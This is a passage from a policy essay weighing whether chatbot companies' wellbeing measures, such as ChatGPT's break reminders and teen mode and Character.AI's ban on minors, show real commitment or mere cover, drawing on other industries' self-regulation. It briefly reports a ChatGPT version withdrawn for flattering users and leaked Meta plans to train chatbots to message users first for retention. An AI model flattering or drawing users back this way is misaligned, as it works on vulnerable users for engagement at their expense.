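This support is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Opposing a bill that passed the Senate unanimously would have looked bad and probably achieved nothing. OpenAI had also already built age prediction, parental controls and a teen mode, so complying may cost it less than it costs rivals without those features. But a company that had come to believe the rules were right would also have supported the bill.

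An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic argued successfully that most of the law should not apply to a company that bars under-18s. The exemption is reasonable if Anthropic's age checks work, since parental-control rules have little use on a service without children.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable law by the end of November 2026. In April, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed a bill that would let parents set time limits on chatbots and turn off notifications. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a broader bill on safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

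Later that month the House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety bills by 267 votes to 117. It left out the legal duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure as its main obstacle. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

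The White House has tried to limit how states regulate AI, but California still passed Adam's Law. Common Sense Media is campaigning against an executive order that it says would prevent states from passing their own AI safety laws for children.

### How long other industries took

| Industry | First voluntary promise | Public evidence of failure | Binding rule | What triggered the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
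| Tobacco, US | 1954, Frank Statement | 2001, review finds no significant benefit from low tar | 2010, ban on "light" labels | Lawsuits and the company files they opened |
| Chemicals, US | 1988, Responsible Care | 2000, study finds members improved no faster | None for the code itself, though other rules covered 75% of its activities by 2002 | No single event |
| Salt, Britain | 2003, retailers offer cuts | 2020, surveys show intake flat since 2008/09 | None | None |
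| Gambling, Britain | 2014, optional limits on betting machines | 2022, experiments find no benefit from slogan | 2019, £2 maximum stake on some machines | Controversy over the machines |
| Social media | 2018, Instagram's time tools | 2021, whistleblower's documents | 2025, Australia's minimum age | Concern about children's wellbeing |
| Chatbots, California | 2024, Character.AI's safety changes | 2025, Raine family's allegations | 2026, SB 243 | Teenagers' deaths and their parents' campaigns |

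By these dates, 56 years passed between tobacco companies' first promise and the binding rule, compared with seven for social networks and just over one for chatbot companies. Lawmakers may have moved faster on chatbots because they regretted waiting on social media. Steve Padilla, who wrote both California laws, said he wanted to avoid "another repeat of the social media disaster".

But the dates depend heavily on which events count. Tobacco's 56 years become 11 if the first binding rule is the warning on cigarette packs. For chatbots, the period could start with Character.AI's changes in December 2024 or ChatGPT's break reminder in August 2025, and it hasn't ended if only a federal law counts. An early rule can also be weak, as SB 243's three-hour reminder was.

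Regulators have sometimes acted before there was evidence of failure. Britain cut the stakes on betting machines three years before researchers published their experiments on the industry's slogan, a separate measure from the stakes. A regulator who waits for conclusive evidence may wait a long time, particularly if companies hold the data.

A more serious problem is that people study these industries because something went wrong. As a made-up example, suppose 100 industries make voluntary promises. Sixty keep them well enough that nobody campaigns for a law. The other 40 fail, and 30 of those end up regulated. Someone who studied only those 30 would conclude that voluntary promises always fail, even though most worked.

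Under the forestalling model, this bias is worse, because a voluntary measure that succeeds leaves no law to study. The bias can also hide failures, since the table leaves out the ten industries that broke their promises without being regulated. British salt reduction, at least in its early years, is the closest thing to a success in the table, and it was included partly because a public agency happened to measure it. The table can therefore show how regulation arrived in well-known cases, but not how likely a new industry's promises are to fail.

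### A duty of care, or better tools for parents

Supporters of stronger regulation want a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards can disappear when they no longer suit the business. The advocacy group cites an assessment that AI companies had kept only half of their general safety commitments to the White House from 2023. It also points to leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

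A duty of care can cover designs that lawmakers did not think of. A law that requires a reminder every three hours doesn't stop a chatbot from making people feel guilty for leaving, but a court could find that this breaches a general duty of care. The duty would also apply to companion apps that make no promises.

The group goes too far in suggesting that OpenAI could likely have caught ChatGPT for Teens' failures before launch if the law had required a risk assessment. OpenAI already tested its models and reported good results, but outside psychiatrists used different standards and found problems. A legal duty to test would help most if someone outside the company helped decide what counts as passing.

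Companies also can't know in advance exactly what a court will consider reasonable. Some might respond by refusing to talk to teenagers about suicide or sex at all, even when a teenager needs accurate information and has nobody else to ask.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for narrower rules. Parents could mark a device as a child's during setup, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark. Companies would offer clear parental controls, disclose paid content and have procedures for conversations about suicide. Ambrose opposes age checks for every user, legal time limits and bans for minors, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could create conflicting rules.

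This approach suits families who want different things, and it doesn't make adults prove their age. Setting a child's age once on a device is also much easier than finding the controls in every app. But few gamblers or Instagram users ever turned on the optional tools they were offered.

Ambrose is also too quick to dismiss time limits and concern about sycophancy. Limits that people could not easily override reduced phone use in a randomised experiment, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users. The better argument against a legal time limit is that no study has shown that teenagers are better off with less time on chatbots. A two-hour cap will also cut off some teenagers while they are studying, unless a parent changes it.

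The two sides mostly disagree about teenagers whose parents do nothing. A tool that a parent has to switch on leaves these teenagers unprotected, while a default that only a parent can lift may restrict them more than they need. Adam's Law requires the default, and from July 2027 researchers could compare teenagers in California with those in states without such a law. Companies could apply California's limits everywhere, which would undermine the comparison but extend the protection to millions more teenagers.

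## Which observable facts separate commitment from cover

California's time limits for teenagers start in July 2027, so nobody will know for some time what they achieve. Until then, parents, journalists and regulators have to judge chatbot companies by what outsiders can see. Seven facts are worth looking for:

1. The measure costs the company engagement or revenue.
2. It is on by default and hard to bypass.
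3. The company named an outcome in advance and publishes bad results.
4. Outsiders can test the measure with adequate data.
5. Breaking the promise brings a penalty.
6. The company's lobbying matches its promise.
7. The measure outlasts the pressure that produced it.

Each of these markers is useful evidence, but each has been misleading at least once in the tobacco, chemical, food, gambling or social media industry.

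### How often companies do what they announce

Wellbeing features are too new for anyone to have counted how many companies implement them properly, but share buybacks have a longer record. In a buyback, a company spends spare cash on its own shares, which usually pleases investors because executives can't then waste the money on perks or takeovers. The board announces how many shares the company may buy but not when, so a company can win praise for the announcement and then buy nothing.

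Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 American companies from 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing executives to show restraint. The companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with a plan bought only 9% of the shares available under it. At that pace it would have bought about two fifths of them after five years, so the typical company carried out part of its plan.

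Westphal and Zajac expected companies to neglect their plans when the chief executive had more power than the board. Their measures of power included whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined during his or her tenure. Companies with powerful chief executives did buy less, but only by about 0.4 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of power. Companies also bought less if they shared directors with others that had neglected their own plans, possibly because boards learned from one another that an empty announcement was safe.

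Many companies adopted long-term incentive plans that were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to the company's performance, but 54% of those plans never granted any shares. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined more than 400 companies over ten years and found that such symbolic steps could still please investors and deter more substantial reforms. Critics fear that announcing wellbeing features will likewise satisfy the public and remove the pressure for anything better.

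David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, concluded that phantom buybacks are rare and that most plans have sound economic motives, according to Phys.org's *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). A company may abandon a plan because a lawsuit or a price war has used up the cash. Anyone who finds an unfinished promise should check what else changed before deciding that the company never meant it.

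The timing of a company's action may also help show whether its commitment is real. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to put the plans to real use, while later ones may have mainly wanted to look respectable. By that logic, the tenth chatbot company to add parental controls deserves less credit than the first, although the first may have acted because it faced the most lawsuits.

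### Acting under pressure

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep such promises. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to regulating themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

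The finding about threats seems to conflict with Britain's salt programme, in which food companies acted under threat and people ended up eating less salt. One explanation is that a threat brings in reluctant companies, whose promises are weaker on average, but also gives every company a reason to follow through. In Britain, outsiders checked the food, so a reluctant company would have found it hard to sign up and do nothing.

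A measure adopted under pressure is therefore not necessarily cover. A promise made under threat is weaker evidence of what the company is like, but it may still work if someone keeps checking on the company. Companies introduced most of the important wellbeing features in chatbots while facing lawsuits, but dismissing them all for that reason would mean dismissing the salt programme too.

Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, and they saw it as a poor way to reform companies with bad records.

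### What the company gives up

An outsider can check whether a measure reduces engagement or revenue by comparing usage and sales before and after it, but companies often keep those figures secret until a lawsuit or bankruptcy reveals them. When Meta experimented with hidden likes, it knew that hiding them by default would reduce its revenue, and it launched an optional version instead. That choice is better evidence of Meta's priorities than its announcement.

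The amount a company spends on a measure is unreliable evidence of commitment, and low-tar cigarettes are the clearest example. Cigarette makers spent billions of dollars on them, and smokers were no healthier. The companies were investing to keep customers who might otherwise have quit, as any business might. Lost revenue is better evidence of commitment, but it is a poor guide to whether a measure works, because some good measures are cheap. British food companies, for example, removed a lot of salt from their products, and none of them is known to have lost sales.

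It is much easier to check whether a measure is **on by default and hard to bypass**. Anyone can open an account, note which protections are already on, and time how long it takes to get past them. A mandatory one-hour break stopped far more gamblers from continuing to play than a pop-up they could dismiss.

But a limit that nobody can bypass may still be too loose to matter, as bwin's cap on deposits was for nearly all its customers. A filter that users can't turn off can also miss much of what it should catch. In ChatGPT for Teens, the "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default and teenagers can't turn it off, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Yet ChatGPT fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five severe harms the institute considers most important.

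### What outsiders can see

To check whether a company **named an outcome in advance**, an outsider needs a dated document that says what the company will measure, and then has to see whether later reports use the same measure. Suppose that a useless feature has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, and that each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one will appear to improve is

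1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A company that can choose which outcome to report after seeing the results will have good news to publish about two times in three. If it has to name one outcome in advance, the chance falls to 5%.

Britain's salt programme did this well. The target of 6 grams a day came first, and the government kept publishing the urine surveys after intake stopped falling. Honest measurement does not guarantee that a policy works, however. The sugar programme also had a public target, and the government reported that companies had fallen far short of it. The outcome being measured also has to concern users. TikTok set measures of success for its 60-minute prompt, but the first was better public trust through media coverage.

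The fourth marker is whether **outsiders have enough data to test the measure**. Outsiders can use test accounts to check whether a feature exists and how it behaves. Measuring how often it fails requires counts of both successes and failures, and measuring its effect requires figures from before its launch or from people who did not get it. Researchers had such comparison figures for the American chemical code only because the law required both members and non-members to publish their emissions.

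Better data may also change what companies do. From 2004, American companies had to disclose every quarter how many shares they had bought back. In *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, Simkovic (2007) took 365 buybacks announced that year, followed them for 20 months, and compared them with two studies from before the rule. Companies completed substantially more of what they had announced, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. Because the comparison is between different years, companies may also have had other reasons to buy, but one would expect this result if executives dislike being seen to break their word.

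An outside test can still measure the wrong thing. The official smoking-machine test used a public method, and cigarette makers designed their products to do well on it. Outside auditors certified chemical companies with no measurable effect on their pollution.

Outsiders can test ChatGPT for Teens, but only OpenAI has the data that would settle the argument over its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI replied that the institute's testing did not reflect how the safeguards work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, answered on the testers' behalf that the delay before parental alerts start working could not explain every failure.

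### What keeps the promise in place

A reader can check for a **penalty** by reading the law and the company's terms to find out who could bring a case, how much they could win and how they would learn of a breach. Sugar fell much further in the drinks covered by Britain's soft drinks levy than in food, where the targets were voluntary, which supports using penalties as a marker.

Customers can impose penalties as well as governments. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified as meeting international standards. How far the companies actually complied depended partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. Similarly, a school district that buys chatbot accounts for its pupils could write a safety standard into the contract and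 refuse to renew if the company fails to meet it.

A penalty written into law may achieve little at first, as with Australia's age limit for social media. A large fine is more convincing once a regulator has imposed it.

**Lobbying** leaves records in public registers, committee testimony and ballot filings. The positions of trade associations are also relevant, because they often oppose bills on their members' behalf. The American chemical association invited the public to "track us" but opposed the disclosure law that made tracking possible, which suggests it wanted less openness than the invitation implied.

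Lobbying that matches a promise is weaker evidence. DuPont supported a phase-out of refrigerants that hurt its rivals more than itself, and OpenAI said it was happy to support Adam's Law only after the bill had passed. A company may also have good reasons to oppose a badly written bill. Support is most convincing when the outcome is still uncertain and the rule would hurt the company at least as much as its competitors.

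To see whether a measure outlasts the pressure on a company, someone has to keep a list of each company's promises and test them again after the hearing, lawsuit or change of owner. Testers who did this with Instagram could not find its "Take a Break" reminder.

A measure's survival is evidence of commitment only if the company had a reason to drop it. A useless measure can last for decades because the company loses little by keeping it. Responsible Care has survived since 1988, and cigarette companies sold "light" brands long after they could justify it.

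Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors has not yet faced this test. The company had warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared, so the ban nearly disappeared along with the service. Bot Mutiny reported that a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October that any sale had to address child safety and age checks, so the new owner is under pressure too. The ban will become evidence of whether the company is committed when officials have moved on and teenagers would be profitable customers.

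### Can a public promise bind by itself?

A public promise can matter even when breaking it carries no penalty, because it gives critics something definite to hold a company to. Employees may have joined because of it, and they can quote it in meetings, resign over it or leak documents when managers ignore it. A promise that began as publicity can therefore become part of how the company works, even if the executive who made it was insincere.

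Some evidence suggests that outsiders can use a company's public promises to hold it to account. Attorneys general quoted Character.AI's privacy promise when they opposed the sale of its chats, and the company then excluded under-18s' accounts from the sale. Fairplay's testers took their list of features from Meta's own claims, and states have used similar claims to sue under consumer protection law. Short and Toffel found that facilities were better at keeping promises they had made without a threat, which also suggests that some companies take their own commitments seriously.

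The evidence on buybacks is less encouraging. Companies that had left earlier incentive plans unused were also more likely to neglect their buyback plans, so empty promises can become a habit. In a related study, Westphal and Zajac also found no evidence that the stock market became more sceptical as broken promises accumulated. Companies in which pension funds and other institutions held more of the shares bought back less, so even professional investors did not enforce the plans.

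Employees can also lose these arguments, as Meta's researchers did over hidden likes and OpenAI's specialists did over the flattering version of ChatGPT. Their objections became public months or years later, through a lawsuit and journalists' interviews.

Promises probably do bind a company over time, but mostly when outsiders can see whether it keeps them. That would explain why investors tolerated unfinished buybacks and why companies completed more of them once they had to publish the figures. If critics punish only broken promises, a company that promises nothing will face little criticism, and other companies will learn to be vague.

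### Applying the markers to chatbots

The table covers ChatGPT's break reminders, the changes to how it handles adults in distress, its teen mode, and Character.AI's ban.

| Marker | Break reminders | Distress handling | ChatGPT for Teens | Character.AI's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs engagement or revenue | Unknown, probably very little | Probably, since the safer model was less popular | Unknown | Unknown, since it lost users but may have saved computing costs |
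| On by default, hard to bypass | On by default, but one click dismisses them | Mostly, though trusted contacts are optional | Mixed: firm content filter, weak Study Hours | On for known minors, strength of age checks unknown |
| Outcome named in advance, bad results published | No | Scores for answers, none for users | No figures for missed alerts | No |
| Outsiders can test it | Whether they appear, but not what they do | Answers, but not effects on users | Most promises, but not error rates | Age checks, but not effects on teenagers |
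| Penalty for breaking the promise | Perhaps for minors in California, until 2027 | Possible through lawsuits | For parts of it in California, from 2027 | Possible through state lawsuits, but no law requires the ban |
| Lobbying matches | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Unknown |
| Outlasts the pressure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Distress handling looks most like real commitment because it changes the chatbot for everyone and seems to have made OpenAI somewhat less popular. Outside researchers have confirmed part of the improvement. Break reminders could help some people, but they look most like cover because OpenAI gives up little by showing them and has published nothing on their effects.

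The teen mode is harder to judge because it combines so many features, and a single verdict would hide that Quiet Hours and the refusals of sexual roleplay are much firmer than Study Hours. Character.AI's ban was the most drastic of the four measures, but most of the evidence needed to judge it is missing.

Adding up the good answers in each column would be a mistake because the markers overlap. For example, a company is easier to penalise when outsiders can test what it does. The markers' importance also varies by case. A weak penalty matters less if dropping the measure would save the company nothing, and a firm default is of little use if the software can't identify children.

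No company has yet been able to show that its measures outlast the pressure, because none of that pressure has gone away. The third row is different because OpenAI and Character.AI could name an outcome and publish the result at any time.

### A trial of break reminders

The effect of break reminders would be among the easiest unknowns to settle. OpenAI could randomly assign adults who often have long sessions to three groups: one with no reminder, one with the present pop-up, and one with a firmer version that counts time across all chats and pauses ChatGPT for five minutes. The trial should exclude minors, since California's law may entitle them to reminders. Everyone would keep ChatGPT's other protections, including its responses to people in danger. Withholding a pop-up from some adults seems acceptable when nobody knows whether it helps.

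For people in the group without reminders, the software would record when one would have appeared, so researchers could compare what people in each group did after that moment. This would leave out people who never chat long enough to see a reminder, the kind of users who diluted TikTok's result.

The researchers would preregister the trial by publishing the main outcome and method of analysis before seeing any results. A sensible main outcome is participants' score after eight weeks on an established questionnaire about problematic use, like the one in the MIT and OpenAI experiment. The researchers would also record sleep, use of other chatbots, and total time on ChatGPT in the 24 hours after each reminder, so that someone who stops but returns 20 minutes later does not count as a success. Participants would know that the study was about chatbots and wellbeing, but not that it was about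 reminders, because knowing that might influence their answers.

The trial would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*².

Detecting a very small difference, 0.05 standard deviations, would take 6,400 completed questionnaires in each group. But if the present pop-up changes the habits of only 1 person in 100, and that person improves by half a standard deviation, the average improvement would be 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 640,000 questionnaires in each group. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1 billion weekly users, so even a trial that large might be possible. It would be more practical to accept that the smaller trial could miss such an effect, and to use the records of time spent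 to see whether the pop-up changes anyone's behaviour.

OpenAI should also say beforehand what result would count as failure, which TikTok did not do for its prompt. It could commit to replacing the pop-up with the firmer version if only that version helped, or to stop presenting reminders as a protection if neither did.

A university team would generate the random assignment, collect the questionnaires and analyse the results. OpenAI would supply usage records for people who agreed to take part, but not the text of their conversations. It could correct factual errors in a draft but could not delay publication past a fixed date. To make its commitment to these terms credible, OpenAI could deposit $20 million with a third party and lose the money if it withdrew or blocked the report. The chance of detection would be close to 100% because a missing report would be obvious.

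A single trial would go out of date as the chatbot changed. To keep the results current, OpenAI could permanently withhold reminders from 1% of adults and let the university team repeat the comparison after each major update. The team would also notice if the company quietly dropped the reminder for everyone else.
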